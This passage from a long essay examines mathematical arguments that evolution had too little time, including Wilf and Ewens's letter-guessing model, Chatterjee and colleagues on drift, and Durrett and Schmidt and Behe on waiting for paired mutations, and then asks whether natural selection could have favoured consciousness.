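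In *The Legacy of the Wistar Conference*, the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse (2022) rejects the arguments made at the meeting but credits it with shaping later mathematical attacks on evolution. Many of those attacks repeat Eden's comparison of two huge numbers and leave out selection. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already told the meeting that this was a mistake. He said nobody thought such molecules had come together at random in one go, and that any serious calculation had to include the advantage each mutation brought.

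### Guessing a word

In *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010), the mathematician Herbert Wilf and the population geneticist Warren Ewens calculated how much difference it makes if selection keeps each improvement. They imagined guessing an L-letter word written in an alphabet of K letters.

Suppose first that the player guesses the whole word in each round and starts again if any letter is wrong. Each letter has a 1/K chance of being right, so the chance of getting all L letters right is (1/K)^L, and the average number of rounds is K^L.

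Now suppose that the player keeps every correct letter and guesses only the others again. The chance that a given letter is still wrong after r rounds is (1 − 1/K)^r, so about L(1 − 1/K)^r letters remain. That number falls to one when

r = ln L / ln(K/(K − 1)).

At that point there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one letter is wrong, so the average number of rounds is a little higher. Wilf and Ewens show that it is very close to

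(ln L + 0.577) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + 1/2.

The paper uses K = 40 and L = 20,000. The first formula gives about 390 rounds and the second about 414. Guessing the whole word afresh each round would take 40²⁰⁰⁰⁰ rounds, or about 10³²⁰⁴¹. The paper prints 10³⁴⁰⁴⁰, and the biologist Jerry Coyne repeats the error in his blog post *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010), but the error doesn't affect the argument.

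In the second game, the length of the word has little effect on the wait. About every 27 rounds, half of the remaining wrong letters become right, so doubling the word's length adds only about 27 rounds. In the first game, every extra letter makes the wait 40 times longer.

Richard Dawkins had used a similar game in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to produce the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" from *Hamlet*. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* explains that a monkey with M keys needs about M^n attempts to type a phrase of n characters by luck, but only about n × M keystrokes if each correct character stays in place. With 27 keys and 28 characters, that is about 10⁴⁰ attempts compared with 756 keystrokes. Berlinski's two-letter word shows the same difference on a smaller scale.

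The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a similar contrast for computer programs, which Schützenberger thought could not evolve. In Chaitin's model, a program evolves to calculate better and better approximations to a certain number. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) reports that trying every possibility takes about 2^N mutations, where N is the difficulty of the task. Random mutation with selection takes between N² and N³, and an intelligent designer who already knows the answer takes about N. The paper also examines whether quantum physics could speed up the search.

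For N = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, blind search needs about 10³⁰¹ mutations, evolution needs between a million and a billion, and the designer needs a thousand. So selection accounts for nearly all of the reduction, and knowing the goal reduces the number by a further factor of between a thousand and a million. If real evolution were like Chaitin's model, a teleological law could reduce the number by no more than that further factor. But selection in his model has to reject programs that would run forever, which no computer can do in every case, so the model doesn't show that real programs would evolve as easily.

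### What a round of guessing stands for

A letter in Wilf and Ewens's game stands for a whole gene, and a correct letter stands for any improved version of that gene. The number 40 comes from a rough calculation for humans. Each newborn has about five new mutations in the parts of its DNA that code for proteins or control genes. A million births a year would produce five million such mutations, or 250 for each of 20,000 genes. If one mutation in 10,000 is useful, each gene has a 250 in 10,000, or 1 in 40, chance of getting a useful mutation that year.

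On this reading, 414 rounds are 414 years, which is far too short for 20,000 genes to change in the whole human species. The figure is so low mainly because the game treats a useful mutation as established as soon as it appears. Wilf and Ewens say that a real calculation would have to allow for the useful mutations that chance removes, but they don't make one.

With the 1 per cent advantage used earlier, only about one useful mutation in 50 survives, which raises K from 40 to 2,000 and the wait to about 21,000 years. Each successful variant then has to spread, which would add roughly 100,000 years in a population that large. Human ancestors also had much smaller populations for most of their history. With a population of 10,000 and 400 births a year, K would be 5 million and the wait about 52 million years.

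That is long, but it is less than a tenth of the time since the first animals with nervous systems appeared, even by the youngest estimate, and it is enough time for an improvement to every gene. The figure for useful mutations is the weakest part of the calculation. Wilf and Ewens call one in 10,000 a rough estimate and give no source for it. If the figure were one in a million, the small population would need 5.2 billion years.

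### When letters depend on one another

*Time and Information in Evolution* (Ewert, Dembski and colleagues, 2012) argues that the game is set up to make the right sequence easy to find. William Dembski worked at the Discovery Institute, the main organisation of the intelligent design movement, and Ann Gauger at the related Biologic Institute. Winston Ewert and Robert Marks were engineers at Baylor University who also support intelligent design.

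Their main objection is that something, which they call an oracle, has to tell the player which letters are right. They say natural selection has nothing like it, because selection responds only to how well an organism does now, not to how close it is to a future goal. To illustrate this, they take alternate letters from "all the world is a stage" and "methinks it is like a weasel". The result is gibberish, but Wilf and Ewens's rule would treat it as halfway between two good sentences.

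Selection doesn't need information about a future goal, so the objection goes too far when it suggests otherwise. If a mutation improves the liver, animals that carry it do better today, whatever happens to their eyes. Selection will tend to keep the mutation because it is useful now, which is all "correct" means in the game.

The objection is right, however, about mutations that are useful only in combination. These are an example of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Ewert and colleagues test how much epistasis could matter by changing the game so that the player keeps only complete words of W letters. In effect, the message then has L/W letters, drawn from an alphabet of K^W letters. The table applies the longer formula to this version.

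| Letters that must be right together | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 414 |
| 2 | about 15,700 |
| 3 | about 600,000 |
| 5 | about 910 million |
| 7 | about 1.4 trillion |

If a round takes a year, groups of three are still feasible, but groups of seven would take a hundred times the age of the universe. Ewert and colleagues say their version isn't meant to be realistic. It makes every mutation in the genome part of such a group, and it discards any group that is only partly right. In a real population, a mutation that does nothing by itself can survive by chance until the next one arrives, so waiting for two particular mutations takes less time than this game suggests.

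The evidence that evolution often needs groups of coordinated mutations is disputed. Ewert and colleagues cite an experiment by Gauger and a colleague, who concluded that turning one bacterial enzyme into another of similar shape would take at least seven coordinated mutations. They put the chance of seven specific changes in a gene of that length at about 1 in 10²². But biologists think that these two modern enzymes descend from a common ancestor, not one from the other. That ancestor may have performed both functions weakly, in which case the change tested in the experiment was never needed.

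Ewert and colleagues also point out that making biotin, a vitamin that cells need to build their membranes, takes four dedicated genes. If none of the four was useful without the others, they would have had to appear together. But a gene may have had another function before it joined the group, or the cell may have used a less efficient process. We would need to know the history of these genes to tell which happened.

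These examples rest on a mathematical theorem called "no free lunch", which shows that every search method, including random guessing, does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Ewert and colleagues infer that a method that does much better than guessing must have had help from whoever set up the problem. Claus Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, replies that evolution doesn't face all possible problems. In most possible problems, two almost identical sequences would be no more alike in their effects than two random ones. In biology, similar sequences tend to have similar effects, so a search that makes small changes to what already works has an advantage.

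That still leaves Schützenberger's question of why biology is like this. If the reason is that similar molecules fold in similar ways, ordinary chemistry already explains it, without the explanation beyond physics that a supporter of Nagel might call for.

### Searching without any guidance

Biologists describe these differences with a fitness landscape, which assigns a reproductive rate to every sequence in sequence space. On a smooth slope, each correct letter makes the organism a little fitter, as in Wilf and Ewens's game. On a flat plain, no change in the sequence affects fitness until the population reaches the target.

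In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues calculated how long a population would take to evolve a new function when selection has nothing yet to improve. The researchers, who include the Harvard mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, do not dispute evolution.

They imagine a DNA sequence of L letters and a target made up of one ideal sequence and everything close enough to it. Outside the target, all sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts from one to another by single mutations. Suppose that d letters are wrong. A random mutation hits a wrong letter with probability d/L, and it then has a one in three chance of putting in the right one. It hits a correct letter with probability 1 − d/L, and always spoils it. So

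chance of a step towards the ideal = d/(3L),

chance of a step away from it = 1 − d/L.

The two are equal when d is three-quarters of L. Pure chance would give the same result, since a random sequence in a four-letter alphabet matches any other in about a quarter of its places. If fewer than three-quarters of the letters are wrong, drift tends to carry the population away from the ideal. With half of them wrong, a step away is three times as likely as a step towards it. *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”* starts with the simpler two-letter alphabet, where the two are equal when d is half of L.

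Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if the target lies inside this threshold, the average search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so each extra letter multiplies the time by a roughly constant factor. If the target reaches out to the threshold, the time is only polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the length. Drift reaches such a wide target quickly only because it includes about half of all sequences.

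One example is a sequence of 1,000 letters, about the length of a bacterial gene, where the target is any sequence with at least half the letters right. About 10⁵³⁸ sequences meet that condition, but drift would still take about 10⁶⁵ generations to find one. Every 16 letters added to the sequence would make the search about ten times longer. Bacteria that divide every 20 or 30 minutes have had at most about 10¹⁴ generations since life began.

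Running many searches at once doesn't help much. There are about 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth. If each had started a separate search that ran for the whole history of life, the searches would have taken about 10⁴⁴ generations in total, and the chance that any had succeeded would be about 1 in 10²¹. Recombination, the mixing of DNA from different individuals, shortens the search by at most a factor of L, which is 1,000 here. Even a large number of targets may not be enough if they are scattered at random.

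These results depend on the plain being flat, and even a very gentle slope would change them. According to the earlier formula for fixation, in a population of 10,000 with half of the letters wrong, an advantage of 3 parts in 100,000 for each correct letter would cancel the drift away from the target. An advantage of slightly more than one part in 5,000 would keep the population moving toward the target until the last letter was right.

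Chatterjee and colleagues reply, in effect, that a sequence far from its target does nothing that selection could improve. This is plausible for a random sequence but less so for a gene that already makes a working protein, and most new genes started as copies of old ones.

### Starting close to the target

Search times vary widely around the average of 10⁶⁵ generations. A sequence that starts only 10 letters outside the target in the example above has roughly a 1 in 50,000 chance of reaching it before drifting far away. The average is enormous because nearly all searches drift away and then take an extremely long time to return. Restarting those searches from the same place would be much faster than waiting for them to return.

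Chatterjee and colleagues describe a regeneration process, in which new searches for the right sequence keep starting from the same point. They suggest that this happens mainly through gene duplication. Most of the spare copies decay into useless DNA, but selection preserves the original gene, which can then be copied again.

The number of searches needed depends on how far that point is from the target. Suppose k particular letters have to change in a gene of L letters. The chance that the next k mutations make exactly those changes, in any order, is

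k! / (3L)^k.

For a gene of 1,000 letters, the chance is 1 in 4.5 million for two changes, 1 in 4.5 billion for three, and about 1 in 10²⁸ for ten. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that about L^(k+1) searches make success very likely even without selection, where L is the length of the gene and k is the number of changes. For a fixed k, the number of searches grows polynomially with L.

A polynomial time can still be far too long. With ten changes to make, L^(k+1) is 10³³ searches. Regeneration explains how evolution could cross a gap of two or three letters, or perhaps a few more in bacteria, but not how it could cross a wide one.

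The next table compares four ways of searching for a sequence of 1,000 DNA letters. A try is a complete new sequence in the first row, a mutation in the second and third, and a pair of mutations in the last.

| How the search works | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Guess all the letters afresh each time | 10⁶⁰² |
| Drift on a flat plain until half the letters are right | about 10⁶⁵ |
| Start at random and keep every correct letter | about 21,600 |
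| Start two letters away on a flat plain, and restart after each failure | about 4.5 million |

*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* raises another possibility, that the origin of eukaryotes was a shift to a different type of solution. For some difficult problems in computer science, search time rises with the size of the problem, peaks and then falls, because a different type of solution becomes available. If the origin of eukaryotes was a shift of this kind, we can't work out how long evolution took just by extrapolating the search time for the old type of solution to larger problems.

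### How common working sequences are

Wilke, a biologist who studies the evolution of proteins, was unimpressed by the theory of regeneration. He accepts the mathematics but thinks it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds where the fitness landscape allows it. He adds that duplication isn't essential, since a population on a nearby peak would also keep producing mutants that could reach the target. Mathematicians can build models in which evolution takes almost any length of time, so he thinks we can learn which of them resembles nature only from evidence.

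This is a little harsh, because the formula for k changes gives how close a starting point has to be. But Chatterjee and colleagues don't show that real genes start that close. They suggest their process could explain genes that arise from DNA that didn't code for a protein, and Wilke complains that they never estimate how often this would happen.

He cites a study estimating that 18 human genes have arisen in this way since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. He also mentions related proteins that now have less in common than two random sequences would. Mutations must have replaced almost every amino acid in them, one or a few at a time, while the proteins kept working. Evolution can therefore follow very long paths through sequence space without crossing a wide region where no sequence works.

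Another of his examples comes from the laboratory populations of *E. coli* described earlier. One of the twelve gained the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after a duplication put a copy of an existing gene next to a switch that was active in those conditions. This is a good example of evolution reusing what it already had. But the ability took more than 30,000 generations to appear, and for years only one population had it, so not every useful change is easy to find.

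Experiments with random sequences test Eden's first possibility, that useful sequences are common. Chatterjee and colleagues mention one in which David Bartel and Jack Szostak made about 10¹⁵ RNA molecules, each with a random stretch of 220 letters, and found some that could join pieces of RNA together. There are about 10¹³² possible sequences of that length, so Bartel and Szostak tested almost none of them. Chatterjee and colleagues accept that a function may sometimes be common enough to find this way, but doubt that this works for long sequences. They also cite a survey of about 10¹⁴ short RNA sequences that found only around 15 peaks.

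Estimates of how rare working proteins are differ greatly. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Szostak tested random chains of 80 amino acids and estimated that about 1 in 10¹¹ could bind ATP, which cells use to carry energy. In 2004 Douglas Axe, whose work Ewert and colleagues cite, estimated that only about 1 in 10⁷⁷ sequences would fold and function as a particular enzyme.

Eden guessed that life had tried at most about 10⁴⁰ different proteins. If 1 in 10¹¹ is right, about 10²⁹ of those would bind ATP. If 1 in 10⁷⁷ is right, the chance of life finding even one working enzyme of Axe's kind by random sampling is about 1 in 10³⁷. But the two estimates are for different tasks, and binding a common molecule is much easier than speeding up a particular reaction. Axe also changed small parts of an existing enzyme rather than testing random sequences. He then multiplied the results together, which can introduce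 a very large error.

Useful sequences are much more common in the DNA that controls genes. In 2018 Avihu Yona, Eric Alm and Jeff Gore replaced the switch for a bacterial gene with random stretches of DNA about 100 letters long. About 10 per cent of them worked as switches straight away, and about 60 per cent needed only one mutation to work as well as the original. Functions like this therefore take hardly any searching to find. This matters for the evolution of bodies and brains, because much of the difference between related animals lies in when and where they use the same genes.

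None of these frequencies measures how far one working sequence usually is from the next, which matters more than how rare working sequences are overall. A function found in only 1 in 10⁷⁷ sequences may still be two mutations away from a gene that an animal already has. We therefore can't conclude from the size of sequence space that evolution had too little time. To show that, Nagel would need to name a sequence that conscious animals required, which he doesn't do, and give reasons to think that nothing close to it already worked and that selection could not have favoured the steps towards it.

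## How long a population waits for two particular mutations

The most serious calculations suggesting that evolution had too little time concern mutations that help only in combination. Ewert and colleagues' game exaggerates the wait for such combinations, because a real population can carry a useless mutation until a second one arrives. Even so, the calculated wait for one particular pair of mutations in a population of 10,000 early humans is more than 100 million years. Opponents of the neo-Darwinian account often quote that figure.

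### How a useless mutation can lead to a useful pair

Suppose an improvement needs mutation A and then mutation B, and that A makes no difference by itself. Let u₁ be the chance per generation that a copy of the gene acquires A, and u₂ the chance per generation that a copy with A acquires B. A population of N animals has 2N copies of the gene, so A appears 2Nu₁ times per generation on average. Each new A starts a family of copies that changes size by chance, and most of these families soon die out.

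The size of a family behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one coin has a 1/k chance of reaching k coins before going broke. A family that reaches k copies typically lasts about k generations, so about k² copies with A are born into it altogether. Each has a chance u₂ of acquiring B, so B becomes likely once k² is about 1/u₂, or k about 1/√u₂. The chance that a family gets that big is 1/k, which is √u₂. Families that lead to B therefore start at a rate of 2Nu₁√u₂ per generation, and the average wait is

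1 / (2N u₁ √u₂) generations.

If u₂ is one in a hundred million, about one family in 10,000 produces the pair. The few families that happen to grow large provide nearly all of the opportunities for the pair to arise.

Durrett and Schmidt (2008), in *Waiting for two mutations*, give the conditions for this formula. The population must be large enough that B normally appears while A is still rare, so 2N must be much larger than 1/√u₂. 2N must also be much smaller than 1/u₁, or new A mutations would arise so often that the time a family takes to produce B would also affect the wait. In a population far smaller than 1/√u₂, A usually has to drift to fixation before B appears, and the wait is about 1/u₁ generations, whatever the size of the population.

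A harmful first mutation makes the wait longer because the families that carry it die out sooner. With u₂ at one in 300 million, a disadvantage of 0.01 per cent roughly doubles the wait, and a disadvantage of 1 per cent makes it about 170 times longer.

### Behe and Snoke's duplicated genes

The dispute began with *Simulating evolution by gene duplication of protein features that require multiple amino acid residues* (2004), by Michael Behe, a biochemist at Lehigh University and a fellow of the Discovery Institute, and David Snoke, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh. They modeled a spare copy of a gene that gains a new feature only after several amino acids have changed, with no benefit until all the changes are in place. Other mutations may disable the copy in the meantime. They concluded that a population would need about a billion members for a feature requiring two changes to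 become fixed within 100 million generations.

The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch replied in the same journal with *Simple evolutionary pathways to complex proteins* (2005). He calculated that such features can evolve within a million years, or much less, in populations of only moderate size. He allowed for several sites in the protein that could each contribute to the new function, as Newton's Binomium's *A Whiff of the BS Model* (2005) explains. Durrett and Schmidt later added that Behe and Snoke had in effect done their calculation for a single individual, and so missed the effect of √u₂.

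TalkDesign, a website critical of intelligent design, also objects to the assumption that intermediate stages are useless, because duplicated proteins commonly modify a binding site that already works. Behe and Snoke had themselves warned, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Bill's math class*, that their simulation overestimated the time needed to produce any such feature in any duplicated gene, because it looked for a particular feature in a particular gene.

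The concern that spare gene copies decay was justified. In 2025, *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* compared *E. coli* with one copy of a gene for a fluorescent protein to *E. coli* with two. Populations with two copies accumulated combinations of key beneficial mutations earlier, but their fluorescence did not evolve faster, possibly because harmful mutations soon disabled one of the copies.

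### Malaria and the human line

In *The Edge of Evolution* (2007), Behe argued from malaria parasites instead of a simulation. According to a review in *The Christian Century*, he contrasted resistance to atovaquone, which requires one mutation, with resistance to chloroquine, which requires two and is 100 million times rarer. Behe estimated that chloroquine resistance had arisen about ten times among 10²¹ parasites, or once in 10²⁰.

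Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so Behe calculated that a mutation of this kind would take 10¹⁵ years to appear in humans. He inferred that none had arisen in the human line in the past ten million years. The biochemist Laurence Moran points out on his blog (Sandwalk, 2012) that this assumes some adaptations require two mutations to occur simultaneously.

### Durrett and Schmidt's fruit flies and humans

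In *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* (2007), Rick Durrett and Deena Schmidt, both then at Cornell University, asked how long a human population would take to produce a particular eight-letter binding site somewhere in a 1,000-letter region of DNA. Binding sites are short stretches of DNA where proteins attach to raise or lower a gene's activity. The average wait was 375,000 years if the region already contained a stretch with seven of the eight letters right, and 650 million years if it didn't.

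Their 2008 paper asked about a switch between two sites. Mutation A damages an existing site of ten letters, and mutation B completes another one nearby that is a single letter short. Any change to any of the ten letters will do for A, so u₁ is one in 10 million. B needs one exact change, so u₂ is one in 300 million. For fruit flies, with N at 2.5 million, the formula gives

1 / (5,000,000 × 0.0000001 × 0.0000577) ≈ 34,600 generations.

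| | Fruit flies | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Effective population size | 2.5 million | 10,000 |
| Wait by the formula | 34,600 generations | 8.66 million generations |
| Wait after correction by simulation | about 43,000 generations | 6.46 million generations |
| In years | about 4,300 | 162 million |

Neither population quite meets the conditions for the formula, so Durrett and Schmidt corrected both results with simulations. Before the correction, the estimate for humans was 216 million years.

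These waits end when the pair first appears in one individual. If only a fraction β of new pairs survive and spread, the wait in a large population grows by a factor of 1/√β. For fruit flies, the wait becomes about 400,000 years if the pair has an advantage of 0.01 per cent, and about 9 million years if it has none. For humans, an advantage of 1 per cent gives a total wait of roughly 270 million years, because A then usually has to spread to the whole population by drift before a successful B arrives.

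Durrett and Schmidt thought the switch very unlikely to occur in humans on any reasonable timescale. Casey Luskin, a defender of intelligent design, has quoted this as an admission by Behe's critics. Moran (Sandwalk, 2015) replies that the calculation was about one particular event, in which one mutation disrupts a binding site and another creates a new one nearby.

Durrett and Schmidt also noted that their 216 million years was about five million times shorter than Behe's 10¹⁵ years. This comparison overstates the difference, because 30 different changes can serve as A in their example. If A also had to be one exact change, the formula would give about 6.5 billion years, which is still more than 100,000 times shorter than Behe's figure.

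Behe argued in a 2009 response in *Genetics* that his 1 in 10²⁰ was an observed frequency, so a theoretical model couldn't overturn it. Durrett and Schmidt published a reply. The frequency Behe cited was probably not that of a simple pair of mutations. Moran (Sandwalk, 2020) cites a 2014 study in which many resistant strains had several contributing mutations, usually four. Some of these were effectively neutral and present before the parasites were exposed to the drug. A new resistant parasite also has to escape early loss and spread before anyone can detect it. We can therefore infer little from the frequency of resistance about how often two particular mutations arise together in humans.

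### Sanford's simulations

Sanford, Brewer and colleagues (2015), in *The waiting time problem in a model hominin population*, simulated a population of 10,000 human ancestors with 20-year generations. John Sanford, a plant geneticist at Cornell, and his co-author John Baumgardner, retired from Los Alamos National Laboratory, are young-Earth creationists. Their paper uses the conventional timescale, so their beliefs about the Earth's age don't affect the calculation.

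They started with a string of DNA letters that were all wrong. The string gave no benefit until every letter was right, when it gave individuals a 10 per cent advantage. The average wait for a successful string to appear and become fixed was 1.5 million years for one letter, 84 million for two, 376 million for three and 2.3 billion for five. With a 1 per cent advantage, the wait for two letters rose to 273 million years.

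The figure of 84 million years is probably too low. To save computing time, Sanford and colleagues raised the mutation rate 10,000-fold and then multiplied the waits by 10,000. But in Durrett and Schmidt's formula, the wait is inversely proportional to one mutation rate times the square root of the other, so raising both rates 10,000-fold shortens the wait a million-fold. Sanford and colleagues noticed that their corrected waits grew as they used more realistic rates, and thought their results were about ten times too short. Going by the formula, the wait for two exact letters, arising in either order, would be around 2 billion years even for their first appearance.

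*On the waiting time until coordinated mutations get fixed in regulatory sequences* (Hössjer, Bechly and Gauger, 2021) also deals with binding sites and similar DNA. This later paper appeared in the Journal of Theoretical Biology and has authors from the intelligent design movement. Ola Hössjer is a mathematician at Stockholm University, and Günter Bechly was Gauger's colleague at the Biologic Institute.

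Critics and defenders of evolution therefore agree that in a small population that breeds slowly, a particular pair of mutations may take longer to appear than mammals have existed if neither mutation is useful on its own.

### One particular pair or any useful pair

To get from there to a general shortage of time, we would have to assume that evolution needed that particular pair. Suppose instead that m different pairs would serve equally well, and that each has an average wait of T. The chance that a given pair has still not appeared after time t is about e^(−t/T). The chance that none of the m has appeared is

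(e^(−t/T))^m = e^(−mt/T),

so the average wait falls to T/m. For the human switch, T is 162 million years. Ten equally good alternatives would reduce the wait to about 16 million years, and a hundred would reduce it to 1.6 million.

Proteins often bind to a site that isn't a perfect match, which can greatly shorten the wait. For Durrett and Schmidt's eight-letter site, the wait falls from 650 million years to about 60,000 if seven correct letters are enough. A random region of 1,000 letters already contains about four stretches with six of the eight letters right, and correcting either wrong letter in any of them produces a working site.

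Behe himself gives a similar example in *Getting there first* (2013), where he compares two inherited conditions that protect people against malaria. Hundreds of different mutations have produced deficiency of the enzyme G6PD, because there are many ways to damage a gene. The sickle-cell mutation requires one exact change to a single DNA letter, and has arisen only a few times, or perhaps once, in the last 10,000 years.

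Sanford and colleagues accept that ten alternatives would make the wait about ten times shorter, or 8.4 million years, but object that this is still longer than the roughly 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. They think there are many ways to make an animal smaller but perhaps very few to give it the ability to do calculus. They also argue that useful changes elsewhere in the genome don't help with a specific problem that needs a timely solution.

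The last point is right if the problem has only one solution and the species must solve it. But nobody has shown that our ancestors faced many such problems, and the wait is much shorter if many different changes would be useful. Suppose that each of 20,000 genes has just one possible switch like Durrett and Schmidt's that would be useful. After an initial delay, a new one would appear somewhere in the population about every 8,000 years. Even if only one in 50 survived, there would be about 15 successes in 6 million years. Single mutations would add many more. During the 1.5 million years that Sanford calculates for one chosen letter, drift alone would fix about 30 unchosen changes in every generation. Those changes are mostly neutral, so they don't show that enough useful ones occurred.

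*New genes arise quickly* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) reports that researchers identified 566 genes that had arisen in one fruit-fly lineage over 35 million years, or about one every 62,000 years.

A population can wait for many pairs of mutations at once, so multiplying one pair's wait by the number of pairs greatly exaggerates the total. If 300 pairs each take 400,000 years on average, all will have arrived after about 2.5 million years. The chemists Menger and Rizvi (2021), in *Evolution of Complexity. Molecular Aspects of Preassembly*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the fruit-fly figures. They think that bats needed hundreds of mutations for echolocation, and that if one pair can take 9 million years, the total must be immense. Bats would wait longer than fruit flies because they breed more slowly and have smaller populations, but they too could wait for many pairs at once.

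### Ways to shorten the wait

Many useful changes may start from standing variation, the variation a population already carries. If every human already has all but one of the letters for a binding site, the missing mutation appears in about 375,000 years, compared with 162 million for the switch. Joseph Thornton, a biologist whose group studied how a hormone receptor gained its present function, argues in *The Blind Locksmith Continued* that neutral mutations can persist by drift until they make another mutation useful. He criticises Behe for ignoring this possibility.

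*Simple mechanisms for the evolution of protein complexity* (2022), a review of reconstructed ancient proteins, reports that one or a few mutations can be enough to make proteins join into groups or even fold in a new way. The simpler proteins already had most of the physical properties needed for these changes, and a huge number of sequences would have worked. This is good evidence that many proteins are only a few mutations away from something new, though the review is not about waiting times.

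Recombination can bring A and B together when they arise in different individuals, but their carriers seldom mate while both mutations are rare. It can also separate a pair that has just formed. Moran (Sandwalk, 2010) discusses work by Lynch in which recombination has little overall benefit because of these effects. Recombination hardly ever happens between neighbouring letters, like those in Sanford's strings.

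Useful intermediates shorten the wait much more. In the earlier example of 10,000 animals, a single-letter change with a 1 per cent advantage took 250,000 generations to appear and escape loss. Two such changes in succession take about 500,000. If the first is neutral, the wait is roughly 100 million generations, because that mutation must usually drift to fixation. Foo, Leder and Schweinsberg (2020), in *Mutation timing in a spatial model of evolution*, prove a related result for a model of cancer. When each mutation spreads quickly compared with the wait for the next, the total time is the sum of the separate waits.

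### What the objection would need for nervous systems

The first animals with nervous systems were probably small sea creatures, so their populations may have been closer in size to those of fruit flies than to those of humans. Suppose they had an effective population of 2.5 million and bred once a year. Suppose also that each required mutation had a chance of one in a hundred million, and that the full combination gave a 1 per cent advantage. For two particular mutations, the first of which has no effect on fitness by itself, the formula gives a wait of about 1.4 million years.

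We can extend it to three mutations by replacing u₂ with the chance that B appears and its own family goes on to produce C. If a fraction β of the finished combinations survive, the wait becomes

1 / (2N u₁ √(u₂ √(βu₃))) generations,

or about 50 million years. That is longer than the time between the first animals and the ancestor of the Eumetazoa on the younger dates, which was at most 35 million years. A nervous system that needed even one particular group of three such mutations would therefore be a real problem for the neo-Darwinian account, at least on those dates.

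A critic making this case would have to identify a feature that early nervous systems needed, then show that it required at least three new mutations, that no smaller set was useful, and that none was already common. They would also need to estimate how many other combinations would have worked, since a hundred equally good ones would cut a wait of 50 million years to about 500,000. A larger population would shorten the wait further.

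None of these papers attempts this for a nervous system. It looks difficult, because sponges have no nerves but have many of the proteins that other animals use at the junctions between nerve cells. Those proteins must have had other uses first, so evolution did not have to assemble all the parts of a nervous system at once.

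## Whether natural selection could have favoured consciousness

An animal can have a nervous system without being conscious, so consciousness might have taken longer to evolve than nerves did. How much longer depends on what consciousness is. Natural selection can speed up the evolution of a trait only if the trait, or something that comes with it, affects how many offspring an animal leaves.

Many philosophers and scientists hold that consciousness is a physical or functional property. On this view, pain is a certain kind of activity in nerve cells, or whatever inner state makes animals avoid damage. An animal with the right brain is therefore conscious without any further evolution. Nagel rejects this view, but he suspects (pp. 41–42) that the link between mind and brain is necessary and only looks accidental because we lack the right concepts. If he is right, consciousness still comes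 with the right brain and needs no extra time to evolve.

But perhaps animals already had working brains, and consciousness required one further change. The earlier formulas can be applied to this change, with the same mutation rate and the same effective population of 2.5 million small sea animals. If experience gives an animal a 1 per cent advantage, a successful mutation takes about 1,000 years to appear and 3,100 to spread. If experience does nothing and the mutation has no other use, only drift can establish it, which takes about 110 million years.

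| What consciousness is | What selection can act on | Extra time for one change |
|---|---|---|
| A brain process or function | That process | None |
| Something more than the brain process, which affects behaviour | Experience itself | About 4,100 years |
| Something with no effects that always accompanies a useful brain process | The brain process | None |
| Something with no effects that depends on a useless change in the brain | Nothing | About 110 million years |

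### Pleasure, pain and benefit

The American psychologist and philosopher William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that feelings must affect behaviour. Burns, starvation and suffocation harm us and feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired help us and feel good. Selection can explain this match if feelings influence what animals do, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would keep its head under water and drown. If feelings had no effects, selection could not have removed such mismatches, since an animal that found burning delightful would still have pulled away.

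James admitted exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they involved experiences that were not vital or not universal. Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, extend his argument to social pain, which they also find closely matched to harm. They think consciousness first helped animals predict one another's behaviour and stay together as a group.

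The match would be very surprising if each feeling had been assigned separately. If 20 basic bodily conditions each had an even chance of feeling good or bad, all 20 would match only about once in a million times. But someone who thinks that feelings have no effects can reply that a single law covers them all, so that any brain process that drives avoidance feels bad. A match is then at least as likely as not. We would still want to know why the law isn't reversed, and a follower of Nagel might answer that the law serves a purpose.

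If pain is a functional property, there is no match between pain and harm to explain, because a state that made animals seek out burns wouldn't be pain. If pain is something more than a brain process, nerve impulses still seem to explain fully why a hand pulls away from a flame, which leaves no role for the feeling. James's argument is a good reason to doubt that feelings have no effects, but it doesn't explain how something non-physical could move a hand.

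### The redness of blood

Sober suggested to Nagel that consciousness might be like the redness of blood. Selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and its colour never had to help anyone survive. Sober adds that side effects often become useful later. Sea turtles dig their nests with their limbs, but the four-limbed body is much older than nest-digging. Consciousness could likewise have begun as a side effect and become useful afterwards.

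Nagel replies on page 50 that this would make consciousness "a giant spandrel". A spandrel is the roughly triangular space left over beside an arch, and the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used the word for features that evolve as by-products. Nagel objects that naming this cause of consciousness would not explain why particular organisms are conscious, or why any conscious organisms exist.

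The first complaint is fair. Chemists can explain haemoglobin's red colour by the wavelengths of light that its iron-containing part absorbs, but nobody can explain in a similar way why a certain brain process hurts.

The second complaint is weaker, because Nagel accepts the by-product explanation of red blood. The need to carry oxygen doesn't make red blood likely, since octopuses carry it with a copper-bearing protein that makes their blood blue. So that explanation breaks Nagel's own rule that the cause must make the result likely. Nagel applies the rule only to remarkable facts, and *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) similarly assumes that a faculty as surprising as consciousness can hardly be a mere by-product of a complex brain. But we can infer little about how a trait evolved from how surprising it is.

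Blue blood does suggest one way consciousness might have arisen by luck. Suppose that ten kinds of brain could do the same work, and only one of them is conscious. More time wouldn't make the conscious kind much more likely, because once a working brain has evolved, selection wouldn't favour replacing it with another that works equally well. A teleological law could make the conscious kind more likely by favouring it from the start.

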